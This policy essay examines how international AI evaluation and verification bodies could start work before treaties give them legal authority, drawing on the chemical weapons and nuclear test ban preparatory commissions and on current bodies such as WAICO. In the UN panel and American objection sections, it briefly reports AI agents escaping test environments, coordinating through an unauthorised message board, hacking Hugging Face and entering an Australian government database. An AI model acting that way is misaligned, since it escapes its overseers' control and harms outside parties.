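# Setting up international AI evaluation and verification bodies before they have legal authority

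## Why a body is set up before it has authority

An international agreement on advanced AI would need organisations to carry it out. Some would test what AI systems can do and report the results. Others would verify that states and companies keep to the limits they have accepted. A verification body gets its strongest powers from a treaty, and treaties usually take effect years after diplomats finish writing them.

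In arms control, governments have filled that gap with a preparatory commission, a temporary body in which the states that have signed a treaty prepare its permanent organisation. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from two commissions. One prepared the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague between 1993 and 1997. The other has been preparing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna since 1996.

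### From adopted text to binding law

Negotiating states first adopt a treaty's text, which settles only its wording. Even this step can fail. India and some other states blocked consensus on the comprehensive test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated it. The Australian ambassador then took the text to the United Nations in New York, where 158 states voted for it and three against (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT)*, 2026).

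States then sign the treaty. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing a treaty that also requires ratification expresses a state's willingness to continue and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but does not yet bind it to the treaty. Ratification binds the state. The interval between the two gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, and it can be long. By 10 December 1993, 154 states had signed the chemical weapons treaty. By Stock's count in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, four had ratified it by the end of that month: Fiji, Mauritius, the Seychelles and Sweden.

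Entry into force is the date on which a treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it, and each treaty sets its own condition for reaching it. The chemical weapons treaty needed ratification by any 65 states, followed by a wait of 180 days, so enthusiastic states could make up for reluctant ones. The test ban has the same waiting period but needs ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Any one of the 44 can therefore keep the treaty from entering into force for everybody.

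The dates below come from the OPCW's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) and the CTBTO's account of its own history, *The Preparatory Commission*, except the date the test ban opened for signature, which comes from a UN General Assembly resolution.

| Step | Chemical weapons | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Signing begins | 13 January 1993 | 24 September 1996 |
| Signatories create the preparatory commission | 13 January 1993 | 19 November 1996 |
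| Commission first meets | 8 February 1993 | 20 November 1996 |
| Last required ratification | 31 October 1996 | Still missing |
| Entry into force | 29 April 1997 | Not in force |

Nine of the 44 ratifications were missing in November 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. One of the nine is Russia's. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*.

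### What has to exist on the first day

The 180 days between the last required ratification and entry into force are too short to set up a verification body. The chemical weapons secretariat had opened its laboratory and equipment store in September 1996, seven weeks before the 65th ratification started the 180 days. By April 1997 it had bought about 15,000 items of equipment, after checking the orders against specifications that the commission's expert bodies had developed and approved. A group of 148 trainee inspectors started their course in January 1997, less than four months before entry into force, and the course used three quarters of the equipment. If nobody had written the specifications earlier, the trainees would have had little equipment to train on.

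Procedures take as long to develop as hardware, because states have to agree on them. A Conference on Disarmament draft of August 1992 listed 23 sets of guidelines, models and criteria for the chemical weapons commission to work out. These included safety rules for inspectors, procedures for handling samples, and model agreements with individual factories. After four years and sixteen sessions, the commission had settled many of them and handed over a list of issues it had failed to agree on.

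Once the test ban treaty applied, its permanent staff would have to work to short deadlines. Under the treaty text on the CTBTO website, the director-general, who heads the permanent organisation, has two hours to acknowledge a request for an on-site inspection and six hours to pass it to the state concerned. That state has 72 hours to explain itself. The inspectors must give it at least 24 hours' notice of their arrival and submit a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. A secretariat can meet deadlines like these only if it already has people on duty, equipment packed and a manual they have practised with.

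There is some disagreement about how complete the system must be when the treaty enters into force. The treaty requires a verification regime "capable of meeting" its requirements on that date, which the CTBTO takes to mean a fully operational one. The plan calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, often in remote places. The United States, in the analysis published as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, holds that not every station has to be working on the first day, and notes that the treaty does not quantify the capability it requires. On either reading, most of the network must be in place before the treaty takes effect.

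### Four things called authority

"Authority" can mean four different things, and a new body may well have some of them and lack the others.

A body set up early can have legal personality, which lets it rent an office, employ people or conclude an agreement with a government in its own name. The preparatory commission for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) used its legal personality to sublet office space from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It also signed a preliminary tenancy agreement for a headquarters that the OPCW would occupy after the commission had dissolved. The nuclear test ban commission has used its legal personality to conclude a relationship agreement with the United Nations and agreements with the countries that host its monitoring stations.

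A mandate, unlike authority over outsiders, is the founding states' permission for the body to do particular work. It directs the body's own staff but places no duty on anyone else. A mandate can set different limits for different tasks. Under the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), the commission may build the monitoring network and operate it provisionally. For on-site inspections, it may only prepare, by writing the manual, devising a training programme, and acquiring and testing equipment.

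Both commissions could also charge every signatory an assessed contribution, an obligatory share of the budget fixed by an agreed scale, so a state could owe dues for preparing a treaty that did not yet bind it. The right to charge dues did not ensure payment. A test ban signatory that has not paid in full within 365 days loses its vote, unless the commission accepts that the failure was beyond the state's control. Kenyon and Sims (2000) point out in *Draft Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission* that the chemical weapons commission had no legal basis for any such penalty. (Ian Kenyon had been its executive secretary, the head of its staff.) In April 1997, 51 states still owed it part of their dues for 1993.

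The last is a right of access to sites, models or data, even when their owner objects. The test ban treaty obliges the inspected state to provide access within the inspection area and not to impede the inspection team's movements, though the state may shield confidential information unrelated to the inspection. This obligation applies to "states parties", the states for which the treaty is in force, and there are currently none.

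The commission in Vienna has legal personality and a mandate, and its members owe it dues, but it has no right to inspect anything. By November 2025 it had 307 certified monitoring facilities, but they operate under arrangements that the host states accepted. It also rehearses inspections by invitation, and it chose Namibia to host a full-scale exercise in 2026.

This division is possible because the powers come from two separate documents. The signatories create the commission by their own resolution, which takes effect the day they pass it. They can give the commission a name, a programme and a budget without anyone else's agreement. The right of access to a country's territory and its companies' premises comes from the treaty, so it has to wait for ratification.

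### How a preparatory commission is built

*The preparatory commission*, a 1993 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compares the Geneva negotiators to architects and the commission to a construction crew. The comparison is helpful but makes the remaining work sound less political than it was. Stock thought the greatest challenge of the first year was that all the signatories were now negotiating the details of a system that a much smaller group had designed.

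Those signatories meet in a plenary, where each has one representative. The plenary approves the budget, the rules and the senior appointments. In the chemical weapons case, it had 162 members by the end and took every decision by consensus, although its rules allowed voting.

Two working groups prepare the plenary's decisions: Working Group A on budget and administration, and Working Group B on verification. The chemical weapons commission started Group A first. At its first session, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993), the commission told Group A to draft a first-year budget, a programme of work, staff rules, financial regulations and an agreement with the host government. Group B was to convene only after the second plenary session. It then split into about twenty expert groups, on subjects such as the composition of inspection teams, training, industrial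 declarations and confidentiality. The test ban commission has the same two groups, plus a panel of financial experts to advise them.

The paid staff form the provisional technical secretariat, under the executive secretary. They do the daily work and hold much of the institutional knowledge, since the diplomats change often. The chemical weapons commission had nine chairmen in four years and one executive secretary. Its secretariat had 123 authorised posts until the 65th ratification and 229 afterwards.

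Most of these parts have a permanent successor. According to the glossary in *A new look at the comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty (CTBT)*, a conference of the states parties replaces the plenary, a permanent secretariat replaces the provisional one, and a director-general replaces the executive secretary. The permanent organisation also has an executive council, which decides whether a requested inspection goes ahead. The glossary shows no interim counterpart to the council, and a preparatory commission does not need one because it has no inspections to approve.

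### Evaluation and verification

For AI, how much of this authority a body needs depends on whether its job is evaluation or verification. Evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Verification means checking whether a state or company is doing what it agreed to do.

One example of evaluation is a 2025 joint test of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Nine participants in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, took part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. One ran about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and the other measured hacking skills on two public benchmarks. The participants mainly wanted to improve their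 testing methods, and they found problems in both strands. The AI models that graded the agents' behaviour disagreed with human graders in roughly 23 and 28 per cent of cases. In the hacking strand, participants found faults in the test environment in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed.

The institutes could do all this with the mandates and budgets they had from their own governments, dividing the runs among themselves. An international body with its own testers would need its own mandate and money, and legal personality to employ the testers. It would not need a right of access for this kind of work, because anyone can download an open-weight model and a developer can agree to let testers use a closed one. It would need that right to examine an unreleased model if the developer refused.

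Verification meets that refusal much sooner. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider agreements that limit AI development by controlling the specialised chips it depends on. Every collection of chips above a set amount of computing power would have to come under supervision. States would declare most of their existing chips on joining. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these chips, backed by tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared computations. New chips would go on a register from the factory onwards, and somebody would have to search for undeclared chips.

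Such a body needs legal personality, a mandate, money and access. Outsiders can locate some AI chips without it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. But satellite images do not show which computations a data centre is running.

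Physical inspection is the obvious remedy, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now and as the method with the strongest precedent in existing treaties. It takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Verifiers may also need access to more than buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check a ban on certain kinds of research, some of them not yet ready for use. One is to review the code a company uses to train its models.

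The same test can be used for evaluation or verification. If states agreed not to release models above a certain level of hacking skill, a benchmark like those in the 2025 exercise would become a tool for verifying compliance. If a company refused access to its model, an evaluation body could test another company's model instead, but a verification body would still have to examine the one it had been refused.

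## Which international AI bodies exist and what they may do

As of late 2026, none of the main intergovernmental AI bodies can make a company hand over a model or a state admit an inspector. Their mandates allow them to test, assess or hold discussions, and most depend on governments or the United Nations for money and staff. The exception on funding is a Chinese-led organisation with its own founding treaty, which will be able to charge its members dues once enough of them have ratified the treaty.

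### The evaluation network

The closest thing to an international evaluation body is the network of government institutes that ran the 2025 exercise on AI agents. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed the network's present name, which drops the word "safety". The United Kingdom became coordinator.

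The network is not based on a treaty. Its American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network and describes the members as government bodies. Neither the British nor the American announcement mentions a common fund or a secretariat. Each government pays its own people, and the coordinator can direct the work only as far as the other members agree. Any power a member has over a developer comes from that member's own law or an arrangement with the developer.

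The members also want different things from the network. The British minister responsible for AI described its mission as public trust. NIST says CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The members have still agreed on methods, and in February 2026 they published a list of shared practices and open questions for automated evaluations. Nobody has asked the network to decide what should follow from a bad test result. Its members' differences would matter more if it had to.

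Pairs of members are also making closer arrangements. Under an October 2026 agreement, reported in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, Britain and Canada will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will pass sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Six of the network's ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, are outside that partnership. An international evaluation body would face the same problem, since some test results, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, are too dangerous to send to every member.

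### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has two AI bodies. The General Assembly created both through resolution 79/325 in August 2025, so neither had to wait for countries to ratify a treaty. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence consists of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting that held its first session in July 2026. Both work within the UN with support from its secretariat, and neither has a separate membership that could be charged dues.

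The panel can bring more attention to a serious incident. In September 2026 it published a brief on the risk of losing human control over AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the brief's account of an incident that July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. But the panel cannot require OpenAI to give it the logs. It depends on experts from AI companies and safety institutes being willing to engage with it, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged them to do, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

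Neither of the two UN mandates allows for binding rules, as Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out. He also says that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. But governments have become more interested in the subject. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. By then, some of those governments had asked the UN's members to explore creating a new institution.

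### WAICO

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at its annual AI conference in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. They included Russia, Brazil, Belarus and Cuba, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement provides for an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

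WAICO therefore has a firmer legal basis than the network or the UN panel, but that basis depends on an agreement that must first enter into force. The agreement needs three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026), which gives no date for entry into force and names no head. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports a briefing at which a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was taking the lead in ratifying. He described getting the organisation running as a task still ahead. That suggests the agreement was not yet in force in mid-November, although President Xi Jinping had announced in July that WAICO had come into being.

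The WAICO agreement provides for a secretariat and a council in which the members take decisions. Neither is a preparatory commission. A spokesman said that China, as initiator and host, would promote WAICO's physical operation. A host government can rent a building and lend officials faster than 38 states can agree on a budget, but the host may then make most of the early choices, particularly on staff and working methods, and the other members would find them hard to undo.

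WAICO will probably not test AI systems. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and Magliveras lists WAICO's functions under it as matching supply and demand among members, helping them build AI capacity, coordinating their strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. Coordinating technical standards is the closest of these to evaluation, and the list does not include inspection. However, Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day adopt binding principles without another treaty. The Chinese spokesman's priorities were more modest and consisted of practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South. Annual contributions from members and outside donations approved by the council will fund WAICO.

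### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, have no joint organisation for AI safety. Xi and President Donald Trump did agree to talks during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries will hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and set up a communication channel for incidents. China also announced both measures, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese report uses "artificial intelligence".

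Officials of the two governments would run both measures, so neither needs its own budget or employees. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Preparatory bodies exist to settle such details in advance. An official who learns that an agent has escaped from a laboratory needs to know already whether to report it, to whom, and how much to reveal about the model.

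The table compares the five arrangements by the kinds of authority they have. None of them has a right of access.

| Body | Founders and legal basis | Money and staff | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation network | Government bodies of ten members; no treaty | Each member's own | Mandates from the member governments |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 | 40 experts, with UN support | Mandate to assess research |
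| Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 | UN support | Mandate to hold discussions |
| WAICO | States that signed the Shanghai agreement | Members' contributions and approved donations; a secretariat in Shanghai | Once in force: legal personality, a mandate and dues |
| US–China dialogue and channel | The two presidents, by agreement at a summit | Officials of both governments | Mandate to exchange views; terms of the channel unpublished |

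Membership of the Western and Chinese camps overlaps. Kenya belongs to the evaluation network and has signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan have also backed the European-led appeal for an international institution, which appeared two months after the Shanghai signing.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the UN on 21 September 2026 (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing by evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.

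The signatories ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Some press reports overstated this request. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, but neither "binding" nor "carry out" appears in the text. The signatories left open who would do the inspecting. The institution could develop methods and train inspectors while states inspected, which would require a mandate and money but no right of access. It would need a treaty to carry out inspections itself.

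Twenty-two leaders signed the Call on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). Governments would have to negotiate any agency, binding obligations or capability threshold, because the Call establishes none of these.

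Guterres immediately welcomed the Call and repeated its request for an institution. The most substantial related step came on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and AI companies together in Paris. The meeting produced a second declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies and six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) backed it. All of these governments except France had signed the September text. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan.

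The Paris text is more specific about evaluation than the September one but vaguer about institutions. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for assessing risks, drawing on the evaluation network's work. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promise to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems. The signatories agreed only to study a mechanism for international cooperation, not to create a new body.

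The companies' promise is valuable to an evaluation body because testers could cite it when asking for access. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, both signed. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the declaration but that it would never work without regulators and people to follow it up. The lack of people is easier to fix, because governments can hire staff for a voluntary programme without passing a law. Someone has to design the standard format and run the repository, but the published accounts of the declaration do not say who will.

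### The American objection

The US government consistently rejects a global authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in India in February 2026 that AI adoption cannot lead to a brighter future under bureaucratic oversight and centralised control, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and Kratsios repeated this in the Security Council a day later.

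The argument is partly about who may legitimately make the rules. Kratsios said that Americans' elected representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. An international regulator answers to voters only indirectly, and some of its members may not hold free elections. Kratsios also fears that a global regulator would slow the adoption of a technology that brings prosperity. He denied that the alternative is to do nothing, saying that the government had worked with leading developers on testing new models, set up clearinghouses for fixing security flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to misuse.

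The argument about legitimacy is the stronger of the two, but it applies less well to harm that crosses borders. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that on the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia's parliament can make such an intrusion a crime, but it has much less influence over how a company in San Francisco contains its agents during testing, and Australian voters have no say in the American laws that might govern it.

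In practice, the United States is more open to cooperation than these speeches suggest. It belongs to the evaluation network and, by its own account, founded it. It agreed to the incident channel with China in the same week as the speeches at the UN, and its treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting. The government evidently accepts shared work on measurement and direct dealings with a rival, but it rejects a body with power over American companies.

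But the United States may also reject a body that prepares for such power. Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and a preparatory commission for a verification agency is meant to lead to such governance. Its founders could still set it up and fund it without the United States, but they could not expect the resulting agency to inspect American data centres, and the United States could veto a binding mandate from the Security Council. An evaluation body with no plans to become a regulator has a better chance of American participation, so its founders would have reason to rule out regulatory powers in its mandate.

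### What the proposals leave out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has drafted the most complete legal text for a new verification regime. Under its draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would hold back the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. Members would limit the size of training runs and ban some kinds of research. An agency would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying what they are used for.

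MIRI's researchers concede that the agreement they propose would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Verification might also leak sensitive information. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting because a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous, but they admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

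That list of drawbacks omits the time it takes to build an agency. MIRI judges that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states carried it out today, and warns that advances in AI could weaken it. But an agency cannot start work on the day states sign. The chemical weapons commission needed four years to prepare, even with a staff and a budget from its first months. If an AI agency took half as long, manufacturers would keep shipping chips that inspectors would later have to find, and developers would learn to do more with fewer chips. A training limit that was strict enough when diplomats wrote it could be too loose by the time anybody enforced it. A draft agreement therefore needs to specify which limits apply during the set-up period and who monitors compliance.

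Several leaders want to start sooner, with whichever states are willing. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. Stubb would personally like a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he left the form open in the Call so as not to put off governments with reservations about the UN, and he hopes that the United States and China will eventually join. Støre regards the G7 and G20, both groups of large economies, as more focused places to advance the discussion. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and has promised to put AI at the centre of it.

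The main argument for starting with a small coalition is speed. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, told the news agency AWP that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He concluded that the European Union and the United States should enforce the laws they already have, but his point about delay supports a small coalition equally well. Twenty governments can pass a founding resolution among themselves, as the signatories of the chemical weapons treaty did, without waiting for others to join.

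Many analysts doubt that a standards body would have much effect without American and Chinese backing, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI that others develop. Without the two countries, a coalition could still evaluate models from any developer that agreed, and leading American developers say they want international rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that countries build evaluation systems to track AI progress around the world. Verification would be harder, because the coalition's inspectors would have the right to enter only its members' territory, and most of the chips that matter are elsewhere.

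Neither the Call nor the public accounts of Carney's board explain how such a body would get started. They don't specify a host city, a first-year budget, who would appoint a head, or whether national institutes would lend staff. WAICO's founders have settled the location and the principle of annual dues, so on paper they are ahead of the governments behind the Call, but their organisation has no stated role in testing or inspection.

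## Choosing the founding document

Governments that want an AI body to start work before it has power over outsiders must first choose the kind of document that will create it. That choice affects how soon the body can start, which states vote on its early decisions and how easily it can take on new powers later. Founders have used or proposed at least five routes.

| Route | Example | What has to exist first | Legal personality | Who votes at the start |
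|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of treaty signatories | Paris 1993, New York 1996 | A finished treaty text | Yes | Every signatory |
| Founding treaty with a low threshold | WAICO | Three ratifications | Yes, once in force | States that have ratified |
| Agency first, verification mandate later | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | The agency's own statute | Yes | The agency's members |
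| Support unit and scientific board | A 2019 proposal for the nuclear ban treaty | A treaty in force among some states | Can borrow a host's | States parties |
| Network with a coordinator | The evaluation network | An understanding among institutes | No | The participating institutes |

### What a founding resolution contains

The signatories of the chemical weapons treaty passed their resolution in Paris, and those of the test ban treaty passed theirs in New York. The New York drafters evidently worked from the Paris text. The OPCW's final report cites the Paris resolution paragraph by paragraph, and the paragraphs on purpose, first meeting, seat, membership, decisions and staff have the same numbers in the New York text. The drafters of an AI resolution could work from either resolution.

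The annex to the CTBTO resolution sets up the commission in 22 paragraphs. Because a new commission has no staff to send out invitations, one of the first paragraphs requires the UN Secretary-General to convene the first session within 60 days of the fiftieth signature. The resolution also asks him to provide the services needed to start the work. A coalition acting outside the UN would have to give the Secretary-General's role to one of its governments.

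A government becomes a member by signing, and nobody has to approve an application. This lets a cautious government help write the inspection rules before it decides whether to accept inspections. It also gives a seat to governments that may never ratify.

A related clause, which allows only nationals of signatory states to join the provisional secretariat, could do real damage in an AI resolution. The chemical weapons commission applied the same restriction, but it had 162 members, so few candidates were excluded. If the twenty countries behind September's Call for Control founded a body on these terms, it could not hire American or Chinese nationals, which would rule out many of the people who have built or tested the most advanced models. Its founders would do better to leave the clause out.

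The test ban commission has its seat where the future organisation will have its own, so staff will not have to move when the treaty takes effect. The Paris signatories also annexed the Dutch government's hosting bid to their resolution, so their commission could later hold the government to it. The bid included three years' rent on a new headquarters. When the commission turned down the original site on security grounds, the Dutch offered another.

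The New York text gives the commission "standing as an international organization", authority to conclude agreements, and any other legal capacity its functions require. It also obliges the host country to grant the commission, its staff and the delegates the privileges and immunities they need to work independently. Immunities protect an international body and its people from the host's courts in their official work. Without them, a local court might order an AI evaluator to hand over unpublished test results or a developer's unreleased model kept on its premises. The details need a separate agreement with the host, which takes time. The chemical weapons commission's agreement with the Netherlands is among the papers of its sixth session, in April 1994, more than a year after its first session.

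The signatories share the commission's costs according to the UN's scale of assessment, adjusted for the difference in membership and for the date each state signed. The commission may also accept voluntary contributions. It has no fixed expiry date and exists until the first conference of the states parties ends.

Ten of the 22 paragraphs list tasks. The drafters called the list indicative and used "inter alia" throughout, so the commission can take on related work without an amendment. Most of what the commission produces is a draft. The operational manuals, the list of inspection equipment and the model agreements all need the approval of the states parties once the treaty is in force.

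The task list is also the hardest part to copy for AI. It requires the commission to prepare the verification regime that the treaty defines, and no such treaty exists for AI. A coalition could still found a body by resolution, but the task list would have to include everything the test ban drafters left to the treaty, such as which systems the body will test, for which dangers, and who may see the results. The coalition would have to negotiate these terms, though this would be a much smaller negotiation than one over a treaty that gives inspectors a right of entry.

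### Consensus and the 24-hour delay

Under the New York resolution, the commission should make all its decisions by consensus, meaning that no member objects. If an issue comes to a vote anyway, the chairman must postpone the vote for 24 hours, seek agreement during that time and report back before it ends. If there is still no consensus, procedural questions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and substantive questions need two thirds. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural or substantive, it is treated as substantive unless two thirds decide otherwise, so a simple majority cannot pass a budget by calling it procedural.

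The delay is meant to produce a bargain. A government holding out alone knows it will probably lose the vote the next day, so it has a reason to accept a modest concession overnight. The majority has a reason to offer one, because a signatory that loses a vote can retaliate by not ratifying. Even with this rule, the commission's first session, in November 1996, ended in deadlock over senior posts.

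The chemical weapons commission worked by consensus throughout, so no government could later reject an inspection procedure as imposed by others. But consensus also gave each member a veto, and the issues left unresolved fill one of the five sections of the OPCW's final report. They concern organisation, verification and technical cooperation, and the commission could only recommend that the first conference of the states parties resolve them early.

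Slow revision of inspection rules would do more harm in AI than in chemical weapons control. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 largely still hold, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. They conclude that inspection protocols for AI would need continuous revision. If every new test required every member's consent, the body would often approve tests for models that developers had already replaced.

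The founders could divide decisions between the plenary and the head of the staff. The plenary would keep the budget, the rules on confidential information and the conditions for releasing results, with the New York procedure as a fallback. An outvoted government might withdraw over any of these. The head of the staff, advised by a technical committee, would choose and update the tests. The founding text has to make that delegation explicit, or any member could bring a dispute over a single benchmark to the plenary.

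### What three ratifications do to WAICO

WAICO's founders instead wrote a treaty for the organisation itself. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed it on 31 July, after the ceremony in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organisation now has 38 founding members, but it can begin once three have ratified the treaty.

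Magliveras thinks this could cause trouble because of the voting clauses. By his account, the council makes decisions in plenary sessions, which at least two thirds of the members must attend. It decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by a vote of two thirds of the members present and voting. He calculates that any 13 of the original 29 signatories could carry a decision, and that if there were only three members, a single vote would be enough.

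Neither figure follows from the rule unless a member abstains. Two thirds of 29 is 19.3, so 20 members have to attend. Two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a proposal needs 14 votes if all 20 vote. International organisations usually don't count members who abstain as "present and voting", so if one of the 20 abstains, 13 of the remaining 19 votes are enough. Magliveras may have rounded only at the end, since two thirds of two thirds of 29 is 12.9. Thirteen is not a minimum either, because further abstentions lower the number. And "any 13" members could not prevail against the rest, because a proposal needs 20 votes if all 29 members attend and vote.

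With three members, two have to attend. If those two split on a proposal, it has half the votes and fails. It passes with a single vote only if the other member abstains. The table gives the numbers when nobody abstains.

| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if only that many attend | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The corrected figures weaken Magliveras's most striking example, but his main worry still holds. In a council of three, any two members can outvote the third. The council will adopt its own financial regulations, set members' contributions, approve outside donations and rule on applications to join. If WAICO started with three members, those three could make all these decisions while the other 35 signatories waited for parliamentary approval. Signatories that joined later would have a vote, but they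 would need a two-thirds majority to change what had already been decided. A preparatory commission would have given all 38 signatories an equal say from the day they signed.

Founders who prefer a low ratification threshold could fairly easily prevent the first few states to ratify from setting the permanent rules alone. The treaty could bar the council from adopting permanent rules until, say, half the signatories had ratified, or it could let signatories vote on the rules during the first two years. The organisation could still rent offices and hire people early.

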